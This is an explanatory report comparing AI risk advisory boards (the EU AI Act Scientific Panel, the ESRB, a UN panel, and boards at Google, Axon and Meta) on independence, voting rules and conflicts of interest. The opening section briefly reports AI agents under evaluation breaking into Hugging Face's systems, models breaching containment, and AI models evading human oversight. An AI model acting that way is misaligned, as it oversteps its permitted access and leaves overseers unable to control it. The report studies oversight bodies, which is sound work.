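# Independence and composition of advisory boards for AI systemic risk

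## What do AI risk boards do, and what does independence mean for them?

An AI risk board assesses large-scale dangers from advanced artificial intelligence and gives advice or warnings about them, but it cannot order anyone to act. AI developers have set up some of these boards, and regulators have set up others. In 2025 the UN General Assembly established one with members from every region of the world. Because these boards can only advise, they depend on others taking their judgement seriously. Others have less reason to do so if a board's members work for, or owe something to, the organisations it would have to warn.

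The European Union's Scientific Panel, for example, has 60 experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The agenda also covered "monitorability" (roughly, how far people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology and security, took part. In August she had told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU counts loss of human control among the most serious security risks, as Cakirtekin (2026) reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*.

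The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, reports that after the meeting the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked them about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety practices. The document mentions no qualified alert, the formal warning about a model that the panel can send to the AI Office. Such a body probably spends more time helping a regulator ask better questions than issuing warnings. The panel also advises on how to test and classify models. One member, the Rome computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, described the problem to the Italian outlet Key4biz, in *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, as finding out under what conditions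 people can safely delegate a given task to these systems.

By then, a UN body had published its own brief on the best known of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced the brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. The panel's 40 members found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents, though they did not predict a severe loss of control. The UN panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU panel, so the two bodies share at least one member. Yet the UN panel published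 its findings for world leaders, while the EU panel's visible output was a set of questions in a regulator's file. Membership alone cannot explain that difference, and the mandate matters too.

### Two legal meanings of systemic risk

In ordinary use, a systemic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society, market or financial system. EU law has two narrower definitions.

The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that builds a model to the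 businesses that build on it. The Scientific Panel's tasks under *Article 68* include alerting the AI Office to such risks.

Financial law instead defines systemic risk in terms of the whole system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to monitor the stability of the EU's financial system. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the real economy and the working of the internal market. Any intermediary, market or piece of infrastructure may matter "to some degree", so the risk need not come from a single source.

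The type of risk affects who has something to lose from a warning. A warning about a model's capabilities implicates its developer, whereas a warning about risk building up across a financial system implicates many firms and the authorities that supervised them.

### How a warning travels

Advisory boards need evidence to issue warnings, and other organizations usually hold that evidence. Members of the Scientific Panel may start work on an alert on their own initiative, and any three of them can ask the chair for a hearing with outside parties. Company documents are harder to get. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the rapporteur, who is the member in charge of a task, needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members. The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains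 the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally two, may read them, so the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without having seen the documents that support it.

Then the members discuss what the evidence means and how strongly to word their conclusions. A member with a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias her judgement or could reasonably seem to, may have to withdraw from the discussion or the vote (recusal). If she stays, she can help to soften a draft long before the vote, and outsiders may never know. The ESRB's meetings, for example, are confidential, and any published account must not identify individual members. This confidentiality protects members whether they speak against their employer's interest or for it.

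Whether a board adopts or publishes a warning depends on its voting threshold, the share of votes required, and on whether that share is of all members or only those present. A qualified alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, so 31 out of 60. An absent or recused member therefore has the same effect as one who votes no. If ten members withdraw, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 50, or 62 per cent. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which not replying normally counts as agreement, and this could reverse the effect for members who do not answer. The ESRB counts only the members present when it adopts a warning.

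The board then sends the warning to the organisation that should respond. For a qualified alert, this is the AI Office, not the company that built the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert must set out the facts and reasons and name the company's point of contact. The panel needs only a "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the legal conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. A qualified alert therefore involves two outside organisations, the AI Office and the company, and panel members could have ties to either.

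A board does not always have to publish what it delivers. The ESRB can adopt a warning and keep it confidential. Publishing the warning takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and the board must first tell the Council, which represents the member states' governments, early enough for it to react. The Scientific Panel's rules call for publishing its opinions and recommendations, except where that would disclose business secrets or the Union's strategic interests. The rules do not mention publishing qualified alerts, so the public might not learn of one.

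In the last step, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to close the alert or use its powers, for instance to demand information or evaluate the model. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more material in the meantime. The European Commission's *Recital 163* mentions investigations as one possible follow-up, but nothing obliges the AI Office to open one. Recipients of an ESRB recommendation must report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing, but recipients of a warning alone do not have to.

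### Four kinds of independence

A board can depend on someone even if none of its members work for the industry, which is often all people mean by "independent."

Independence from developers is the most familiar kind, and a board member can lose it without being employed by one. Suppose a professor's laboratory depends on a developer's grants. She serves in a personal capacity, meaning that she takes no instructions from an employer or a government. She owes the regulator nothing and has no earlier decision to defend, but her laboratory could still lose its funding if she gives a warning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, was concerned about this sort of tie when it wrote to the Commission about the future panel. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks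 and academics as an indirect way to influence enforcers.

Governments can influence a board even when it takes no company money. According to Kai Zenner's *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission needed the member states' approval for the Scientific Panel's rules, and the states used this to press for national quotas. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament but wrote in his own name, doubted that every small country could supply an expert ready for the job. This failure is mild because a quota affects who gets a seat, not how that person votes, and the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone. It would be much worse if a ministry expected its national to vote down an alert about a domestic company.

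The body that appoints and pays board members has influence over them, whatever their other ties. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and closed it a week later, after protests over some of its members, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) recount in *How to design an AI ethics board*. The case shows how quickly an appointing body can close a board, but not that Google was suppressing a warning, since the council had issued none that Google wanted to hide. A subtler tie appeared in the EU in 2026, when the AI Office gave a lead scientific role to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to a Commission statement in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's list of panel members in November also included him, which means that a panel member has a post with the office that would receive the panel's alerts. This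 tie does not involve any developer, and there is no sign that it has swayed him.

Members' own past decisions can also compromise their independence, even without outside pressure. The rules bar a central bank governor on the ESRB from holding a post in finance or central government, but he may still have to consider a warning about risks that grew under policies his own bank chose. The Scientific Panel's rules address a version of this problem. When the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether that work could compromise her current task on the panel, and reassign the task if so.

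### Four arrangements

Existing boards combine these dependencies in different ways, according to who appoints the members and whom they warn.

- A board of addressees: EU law fills most of the ESRB's voting seats by office, chiefly with the governors of national central banks, and the board warns the Union, its member states and financial authorities, including institutions that its own members lead.
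- A board created by a developer: the company chooses the members, and they advise or warn the company's own leadership, which they usually cannot force to act, as Schuett and colleagues observe.
- A panel that serves a regulator: the Commission appointed the Scientific Panel, as it announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and the panel warns the Commission's own AI Office.
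- A body that stands apart from addressees, developers and regulators: the UN General Assembly appointed the members of the international panel, and they inform governments and the public, with a first report for a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

Each arrangement seems to have its own weak point. Members who also receive the board's advice have past decisions to protect. A developer that appoints its own board is also the company the board may need to warn about, so the board can lose its independence from its appointer and from the subject of its warnings at the same time. A regulator's panel may be independent of industry but still depend on the regulator. An intergovernmental body has to work with the states that created it, and even the UN's advisers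 are not fully separate from governments, because the General Assembly consists of governments.

### Knowledge and ties

Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies is difficult because people without those ties often know less. The people with the best knowledge of advanced models, and the best access to them, tend to have worked with the companies that build them.

Zenner wants the Scientific Panel to include members with direct experience of testing advanced models from outside the companies. He accepts that the best researchers often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to probe models for weaknesses. He thinks this need not matter as long as a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, wanted seats left open to people from outside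 Europe because it considers advanced expertise on AI risks scarce worldwide. The Commission itself has had to hire outside specialists, including the model-testing organisation METR, to help it spot signs of AI models evading human oversight, as The Irish Times (2026) reported.

Access to AI models has been just as scarce. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that European regulators depended on companies to offer access voluntarily. The Commission has been able to demand information since its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. But the companies write the answers, and regulators need some familiarity with the companies' work to notice what an answer leaves out.

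ICCL rejects the bargain. Its letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who says a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and must be eliminated. ICCL also argues that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel were not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case earlier that year. Experts with conflicts could join the separate advisory forum, where industry has a place anyway. The letter is less convincing on whether there are enough impartial experts. It quotes an American official who finds truly neutral academics "increasingly rare" in a range of fields, but ICCL then tells the Commission that excellent and impartial ones will be easy to find because public money already funds the best. Both claims could be true, but only if public funding keeps enough specialists in advanced AI free of company money, and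 the letter doesn't give the number of such specialists.

Zenner's answer has a different gap. Balance across a group of 60 helps when all 60 vote, but much less when three of them read a company's documents and tell the other 57 what is in them.

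## What happens when a board's members are also the ones it must warn?

The ESRB is the clearest case of a board whose members run the institutions it warns. The EU created it after the global financial crisis, during which no authority was responsible for monitoring risk across the Union's whole financial system. It began work on 20 January 2011, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by four of its senior members. Before it opened, critics predicted that central bankers would struggle to warn themselves. The board has since warned 18 countries about their housing markets, and in June 2026 it warned about advanced AI models, so the prediction can now be checked against its record.

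### Seats, addressees and majorities

The ESRB's decision-making body, the General Board, has 37 voting members. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), 27 of them are normally the governors of the national central banks, although a country where a different authority leads on financial stability may send someone from that authority. The president and vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB) also vote, and the president chairs the board. The Commission has one vote, and so does the chair of each of the three European Supervisory Authorities, the EU bodies responsible for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets.

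The board's own advisers hold the remaining four votes. The chair and vice-chairs of its scientific committee, whose members are mostly academics, hold three, and the chair of its technical committee, where staff of the member institutions sit, has one. Those who attend without voting include a senior official from each member state, usually from a national supervisor, as well as the head of the ECB's bank supervision and the head of the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks.

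The board can address a warning to the Union, member states, any of the three European authorities, national supervisors, the ECB as a banking supervisor, or the authorities that resolve failing banks. It can also address a recommendation about EU law to the Commission. Up to 33 of the 37 voters therefore lead or represent a body that the board may have to warn. The exact number depends on which central banks supervise banks or set rules against system-wide risk in their own countries.

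The majority depends on the decision. In votes, the regulation's fractions come to this:

| Decision | Majority | If all 37 vote | If only 25 attend, the ordinary minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a warning | More than half of the voting members present | 19 | 13 |
| Adopt a recommendation | Two-thirds of the votes cast | 25 | 17 |
| Publish either one | Two-thirds of the votes cast | 25 | 17 |

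An abstention therefore works like a "no" when the board votes on adopting a warning, but it isn't counted when the board votes on publishing it. At full attendance, 13 members can keep a warning confidential but can't stop the other 24 from adopting it.

Members must act "solely in the interest of the Union as a whole" and may not take instructions from anyone. But no article requires a governor to withdraw from a vote on a warning to their own country, though the board's rules of procedure could add this requirement. Members who could receive warnings also influence what reaches the vote through the Steering Committee, which reviews the documents beforehand. The scientific committee holds only one of the Steering Committee's 14 seats.

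Recommendations, unlike warnings, carry a duty to act or explain within a set timeline. The addressee sends its answer to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB, and the ESRB judges whether it is adequate. If the ESRB finds that a published recommendation was ignored, Parliament may ask the board's chair to present that finding. So a governor can vote for a recommendation, receive it at his own central bank, and later help decide whether the bank's explanation was adequate.

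### The objection

Suppose house prices and mortgage debt grow out of control in a country where the central bank also supervises lenders. A warning about the boom is then partly a judgment on the central bank's own staff, and their governor votes on whether to issue it.

The Centre for European Policy (CEP), a think tank in Freiburg, raised this problem in *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* (2009), while the board was still a proposal. At the time, central banks in 15 of the 27 member states helped supervise individual banks, so they could end up in the "rather bizarre situation" of addressing measures to themselves. CEP doubted that these central banks, the three European authorities or the Commission would keep enough critical distance to judge a risk objectively. It also thought that their membership would weaken the board's credibility.

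The Commission's conflict of interest would produce too much convenient advice, rather than too little criticism as with the central banks. Its representative could vote for recommendations on EU legislation that the Commission already wanted, and the Commission could then cite the board in support.

One of the two remedies CEP offered was to give outside experts votes, and the final law partly did so. The proposal had 33 voters, and the law added four: three from the scientific committee and the chair of the technical committee. But three outsiders among 37 voters can change a result only when the others are closely divided.

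The other remedy was to let the General Board propose warnings and have a smaller body decide on them. Its members would be the six members of the ECB's executive board and four central bankers from countries outside the euro who had no supervisory duties at home. In 2009 this would have removed most of the conflict, but it depended on the deciders' institutions staying out of supervision. It would not work today because the ECB has since become a banking supervisor. The current regulation lists the ECB as a possible recipient of warnings in that role, so six of the ten deciders would come from a body they might have to warn.

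In *A systemic risk warning system*, the economist Sibert (2010) called the planned board too big, too homogeneous and not independent, "a lumbering army of 61 central bankers and related bureaucrats" once its non-voting members were included. She proposed instead a committee of five: a macroeconomist, a microeconomist, a financial engineer, a research accountant and a practitioner. She argued, drawing on social psychology, that people in larger groups coordinate less well, put in less effort and have more colleagues to look foolish in front of.

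Sibert's committee would have excluded supervisors and regulators. Supervisors may come to serve the industry they watch (capture) and then share its blind spots. Both groups' failures had also helped cause the crisis, and she thought independent observers were more likely than "the perpetrators" to report those failures. Even an honest official might hold back an unusual idea to protect their career. She wanted the five members to be well paid, to have no other job, and to be prominent enough that their careers would depend on getting the assessment right.

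This argument is about board size as well as conflicts of interest. A board of 61 professors would also be unwieldy, while a board of five central bankers would still have to judge its own members' work.

### What addressee-members bring

The ESRB review calls the board's wide membership a key asset because it brings together every authority that contributes to financial stability and lets them compare risks across countries and types of institution. The review cites majority voting and the Secretariat, the board's permanent staff, as safeguards against self-interest. Majority voting stops any one member from blocking a warning, and the review describes the Secretariat as impartial. The head of the Secretariat, however, takes directions from the ECB president and the Steering Committee.

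They also argue that members have reasons to act on what the board decides. An authority that has helped to draft a recommendation understands it and has less room to dismiss it as uninformed. The review suggests that a national authority facing political obstacles at home may sometimes welcome a recommendation. For instance, a central bank that wants tighter mortgage limits but needs its government's consent gains from an EU recommendation for them. Its governor would then be an addressee-member with an interest in a strong warning, a possibility that neither CEP nor Sibert considered.

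Giving a seat to a body that holds data doesn't guarantee the board access to that data, which weakens the argument that members bring data. The three European authorities hold detailed reports on individual banks, insurers and trades, and their chairs vote on the board. Yet the ESRB has to request these reports case by case, explaining why each set of data matters to the whole system. Under the regulation as consolidated in November 2025, an authority can still send a request back for more justification. The review calls the process "cumbersome and slow", although it adds that the authorities have always complied in the end. During the market turmoil of March 2020 and the bank failures of March 2023, the ESRB did not have immediate access to the balance-sheet data it needed to see how losses on assets and withdrawals of funds might worsen each other.

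Sibert had proposed another way to get the data. Drawing on the economist Andrew Lo's testimony to the US Congress, she wanted the eurozone to set up a separate agency to collect balance-sheet data from all financial firms, which her five well-paid researchers could then interpret. With such an agency, a board would not need supervisors as members to learn what supervisors know. She conceded that the agency would be expensive and would need new reporting rules, and that data alone would mostly reveal the symptoms of fragility. Her proposal also doesn't solve the problem of acting on a warning, because the researchers could publish one but would have no supervisors to send into a bank.

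### Fifteen years of warnings

By late 2024, the ESRB had counted four rounds of warnings. The last column of this table adds the number of votes the warned countries had on the board, which had 38 voters until the United Kingdom left the EU.

| Date | Subject | Addressees | Votes held by the warned countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | Housing | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | 8 of 38 |
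| 27 June 2019 | Housing | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | 3 of 38 |
| 2 December 2021 | Housing | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | 4 of 37 |
| 22 September 2022 | The whole financial system, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | The Union and its supervisors | Nearly all |

The first warnings came five years and eight months after the board opened. The delay fits the critics' prediction, but it is weak evidence that the board was reluctant to warn, because it was already making recommendations, which need a larger majority. In December 2015, for example, it asked national authorities to apply one another's protective measures to their own banks on request. Outsiders would also not know about any warnings the board kept confidential.

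The housing warnings contradict the simplest version of the objection. Central bankers did vote to warn countries whose governors sat on the same board, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. This may have been possible because no round named countries with more than eight votes, so most voters were judging another country's housing market. A governor who expects their own country to be considered later may still go easy on the others, and confidential meetings would hide that. All 18 country warnings concerned housing, and nobody outside the board can tell whether it was the only risk that deserved one.

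According to the review, all 18 countries tightened their rules after the warnings, mostly by making banks hold more capital or limiting what people could borrow. Later assessments found the measures sufficient in eight countries and inadequate in ten. The board sent recommendations to eight of those ten and left Bulgaria and Croatia for reassessment in early 2025. A warning alone was therefore followed by an adequate response in fewer than half the countries, and some of those might have tightened their rules anyway.

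The figures for recommendations look much better. By late 2024 the board had made 30 on its own initiative and assessed the responses to 24. It graded 61 per cent of addressees fully compliant, 16 per cent largely compliant and 3 per cent partially compliant, while the other 20 per cent did nothing but gave an explanation that the board accepted. It has only ever found one jurisdiction non-compliant, over a recommendation about sudden demands for collateral in financial markets.

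This result is hard to interpret. One recommendation can have a single addressee and another 90, and the calculation counts every grade equally, so the recommendations with the most addressees dominate the result. The ESRB also awards the grades itself. High compliance could mean that recommendations work, or that a board made up of addressees only recommends what two-thirds of them are already willing to do. The review suggests that authorities often act early to avoid a recommendation. That may be true, but the grades can't show it, because a country that acts in time never receives a grade.

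The people who wrote the review were hardly neutral either. They were a central bank governor who is also the ESRB's first vice-chair, the vice-president of the ECB, the chair of the technical committee and a professor from the scientific committee. They saw "no reason" to change the membership. The review is reliable on what the board did, but much less so on whether a different board would have done more.

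### Evidence from other countries

The ESRB can't be compared with a version of itself that has different members, but many countries have created financial stability committees, in which several agencies meet to discuss risks to the whole system. Rochelle Edge of the US Federal Reserve Board and Nellie Liang of the Brookings Institution studied 58 countries and found such committees in 41, according to Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability*. Only two committees could set policy directly, and 11 could tell an agency to act or explain why it had not. Most seemed designed for sharing information. In *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, Edge and Liang (2019) judged that about a quarter had both good procedures and good tools.

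Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, tested whether a committee's design is associated with use of the countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital that authorities make banks build up while credit is growing quickly, so that the banks can draw on it in a downturn. Raising the buffer is unpopular with banks when it does the most good, so its use is a fair test of willingness to act early. Edge and Liang found that countries were more likely to use the buffer if their committees had stronger governance and fewer member agencies. They attributed the second effect to easier coordination.

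The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), defines a strong committee as one with tools and a voting process. Countries were even more likely to raise the buffer if the committee or the finance ministry could set it directly. Edge and Liang suggest that a body given this new job must set up a regular process for evaluating emerging risks, which an older institution may not do. In slides on an early draft, Edge and Liang (2019) reported that the link between good governance and use of the buffer did not hold for central banks.

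These results support Sibert on size, since the ESRB has 78 member institutions, but not on removing supervisors. The typical committee in the data brings existing regulators together, and the stronger committees acted more often with those regulators still as members. The finding about finance ministries also casts some doubt on the idea that distance from government makes a body willing to act. These are correlations, though, and a country's worry about credit booms may lead it both to create a strong committee and to raise the buffer. The results also may not apply to boards that can only warn, because deciding on a buffer is an exercise of power.

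The United States and the United Kingdom mix insiders and outsiders differently. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, created by Congress in 2010, has ten voting members: nine heads of federal bodies, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs it, and an independent insurance expert. Like the ESRB, the council would mostly address its recommendations to its own members' agencies. Five of the 12 voters on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee are external members appointed by the finance minister. If those five agree, they need only two insiders to win a vote, whereas the ESRB's three scientific members would need 16 colleagues at a full meeting. The British committee can also give regulators binding directions on some matters, so its external members share in those decisions.

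### The warning on frontier AI models

On 25 June 2026 the ESRB's General Board adopted the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The warning covers advanced general-purpose models that can materially help people attack or defend computer systems. The board had just raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe", from "elevated" in March, according to the ESRB's press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), published with the warning on 7 July.

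The warning is mainly about time. When a researcher finds a serious flaw in widely used software, the maker usually has 90 days to repair it before the flaw becomes public. Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take experts days or weeks. The board estimates that it now takes minutes or hours with the new models, which can also find many more flaws. Banks test each repair before installing it, because a faulty one can take down their systems. If dozens of critical repairs arrive together, a bank has to choose between leaving itself exposed and skipping tests. Many banks rely on the same software and cloud companies, so they could face that choice at the same time, and trouble could spread through payments and other shared services.

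The board expects the models to help defenders too, but only over several years. Until then, it believes attackers will have the advantage. It also states that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk exists.

The ESRB's warning is labelled "of a general nature", and no article lists its addressees. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish supervisor, interpreted it as a formal warning to the EU in *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system*. In practice, it is directed at the people who adopted it. Under the warning, all ESRB members should consider what the models mean for the resilience of financial institutions, supervisors should see that payment and settlement systems are protected, and financial authorities should make sure that the directors of private institutions take the danger seriously. The Commission, the three European authorities, the ECB and the central banks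 all had votes on the warning, which assigns work to most of them.

The ESRB's warning includes some self-criticism. The ESRB lists four areas in which the models weaken the financial sector, and one is "the capability of authorities", including their stress tests and their preparations. But it names no authority that has fallen behind. The only one it singles out is the ECB, which it cites as an example of current work for asking large banks to assess the threat and produce action plans by 31 October 2026.

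AI developers have no seat on the board, and the regulation lists only public bodies as addressees. In its warning, the board mentions developers as the source of the models, as companies that banks depend on, and as one of several groups that should take part in a coordinated response. It does not ask them to delay or restrict a model. It most clearly wants them to provide access to new models. It calls for measures to give the Union and its member states adequate access, so that European banks can find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

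### Was this an easy warning to give?

A board can probably still warn its own members, and this seems to be easier when the risk comes from outside. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced models with these abilities in the spring of 2026, and the board issued a general warning before the end of June. Its earlier general warning, in 2022, also followed an outside shock, the invasion of Ukraine. Both times the board could address nearly all its members without accusing any of them of causing the problem. When the risk was domestic, as in housing, it warned particular countries, and most of the voting members were not from those countries. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only two general warnings.

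Another explanation, besides blame, is that by June a warning about these models was no longer controversial among financial authorities. The British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had said in a joint statement in May that the models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, as Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. The Bank of England also published a report on the danger, which PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) covered alongside the ESRB's warning. British and EU institutions, with quite different boards, reached much the same view within weeks of each other. When the evidence is this visible and the company responsible is foreign, a board's membership may make little difference to whether it issues a warning.

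The source of the risk was not entirely outside the ESRB members' remit. The ESRB describes the financial system's repair practices as mostly reactive and admits that it is hard to know where a given institution uses AI. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, and ESRB members supervise those banks. One voting member, the Commission, has authority over the developers through its AI Office. In its warning, the ESRB describes the AI Act's stricter rules for models with systemic risk but does not ask the Commission to apply them in any particular way. Such a request would have gone to one of the board's own voting members, though a board without a Commission vote might have left it out too, since the Commission could not yet enforce those rules in June.

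The board also issued a warning rather than a recommendation, which would have obliged supervisors to act or explain by a set date. The voting threshold was probably not the obstacle, because publishing the warning took the same two-thirds of votes cast as a recommendation would have. Members may have been less willing to set themselves deadlines than to publish a general text. Or they may have thought the subject too new for precise instructions, which would be reasonable given that the models had been public for a few months.

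The response to the warning is the best recent evidence for those who defend having addressees as board members. The three European authorities welcomed the warning the day it came out, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported that by early August the authorities had issued a joint statement that cited the warning and encouraged supervisors to raise the risks with financial firms, and that they said their oversight of critical technology suppliers would increasingly cover frontier AI. In Sweden, Finansinspektionen and the central bank jointly told financial institutions to prioritize the work. Five outside researchers could not have prompted all of this. But the ECB's request to banks already appears in the warning, so at least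 that response did not depend on the warning.

The board's lack of ties to AI developers also left it with little direct view of what they had built, whereas on housing it could draw on supervisors who know the lenders. Much of the evidence in the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis behind the warning, came from outside the board's membership. The paper measures the models' progress using tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which the latest models could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. Models from late 2025 had managed 34 per cent on average. The paper acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. It also describes how neither developer at first gave EU institutions access to its model, and how Anthropic later widened access but then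 withdrew it, citing US export controls.

The board may face a harder decision once the banks have submitted their action plans. If the plans are poor, the obvious next step is to send the banks' supervisors a recommendation, with a deadline and a duty to explain any failure to comply. Those supervisors include the ECB, whose president chairs the board.

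## Can a board created by an AI developer warn against that developer?

Governors on the ESRB at least hold their seats by law. Members of an advisory board set up by an AI developer usually depend on the company for their appointment, their pay and most of what they know about its products. Some members have criticised their companies anyway, and companies have sometimes listened, but few of these boards have been able to make a company wait while the criticism was addressed.

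Developers have tried two main arrangements, outside advisers and committees of directors, which differ in legal status. Outside advisers can tell a company's leaders that a product is too dangerous, but the leaders are free to ignore them. A committee of directors is part of the board that legally runs the company, so it can have the power to stop a product. However, such a committee isn't strictly an advisory board, and its members share responsibility for the company they would be warning.

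### Where a warning can get stuck

Schuett and colleagues describe five choices a company makes when it designs an ethics board: the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making and resources. They reason from a handful of existing boards and don't measure results, so their paper is more useful for finding where a warning could fail than for judging how often warnings do fail.

A board's legal form determines how exposed its members are to pressure from the company. An internal board consists of employees, who know how the company works and whom to ask. But senior managers can disband it, and an employee who opposes a profitable launch has little protection from reprisals. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract can oblige the company to follow the board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence for a company that refuses is liability for breach of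 contract.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, is the most elaborate external board that Schuett and colleagues discuss. Meta funds a trust several years in advance and appoints the trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members. Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board at an AI company that could make binding decisions. However, the Oversight Board's binding power covers only posts and accounts, so it cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model.

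Schuett and colleagues consider the first round of appointments the most important because a bad one can destroy the board. They would allow removals only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case. A board that chooses its own members after the first round is also harder for the company to steer. But these rules protect whoever is already on the board, and if the company starts with a friendly group, that group can keep choosing friendly successors.

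A board's powers matter most just before a release, when the company can still change course easily. The board might commission outside tests, take its concerns to the directors or, if it has the power, delay the launch. But it can't respond to an emergency if it meets only when the company calls it, and a very high voting threshold or attendance requirement makes it less likely to act. As a compromise on binding decisions, the paper also suggests letting the company's directors override the board, but only with as large a majority as the board itself had, so setting aside a unanimous warning would require a unanimous vote of the directors.

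A board can warn only about problems it knows of. Outside boards see public information and whatever the company shows them. Managers can leave out a bad result, send it late or bury it in a long document, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise boards to combine sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees. A board could also receive reports from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who has found a serious flaw in a model that her manager wants to release. She could report it without making dangerous technical details public, provided she trusted the board not to expose her.

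Higher pay gives board members enough time to study a hard case, but it also gives them more to lose if the company can drop them. Axon, an American maker of police equipment, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000 plus travel. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. If a company funds its board years in advance, members still get paid but the company has less leverage over them.

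Schuett and colleagues point out that companies are least likely to create the most independent boards, because creating one means giving up control. They add that a board can make a company less careful if other safety teams expect the board to catch mistakes and so check their own work less thoroughly.

### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019 Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight outside members. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. It could comment on Google's plans but couldn't block a product. Employees petitioned to remove one member, Kay Coles James, and another, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he had declined to serve because he didn't think the council was the right forum for his work. Google closed it just over a week after announcing it, before it had met.

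The council's failure shows how much a board depends on the company's initial choice of members. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose them, as Meta did for its Oversight Board.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, created an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board that lasted three years. Axon's directors appointed the first members of the eleven-person board, and the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, supplied staff, did research and drafted reports. The board had no binding powers, but it could publish its views and did so in two annual reports. In the first, from 2019, it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so.

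In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its advisory board on that plan. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned publicly. Axon paused the project within days, but the plan had also drawn wide outside criticism, so it is unclear how much the resignations contributed.

The board's advice had worked when Axon asked for it, but the board couldn't require Axon to consult it. The mass resignation got the members' objection into the news but effectively ended the board. The members who resigned may have helped to stop one product, but they had no say over the next one. Axon later set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain, to comment on a limited number of products.

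### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

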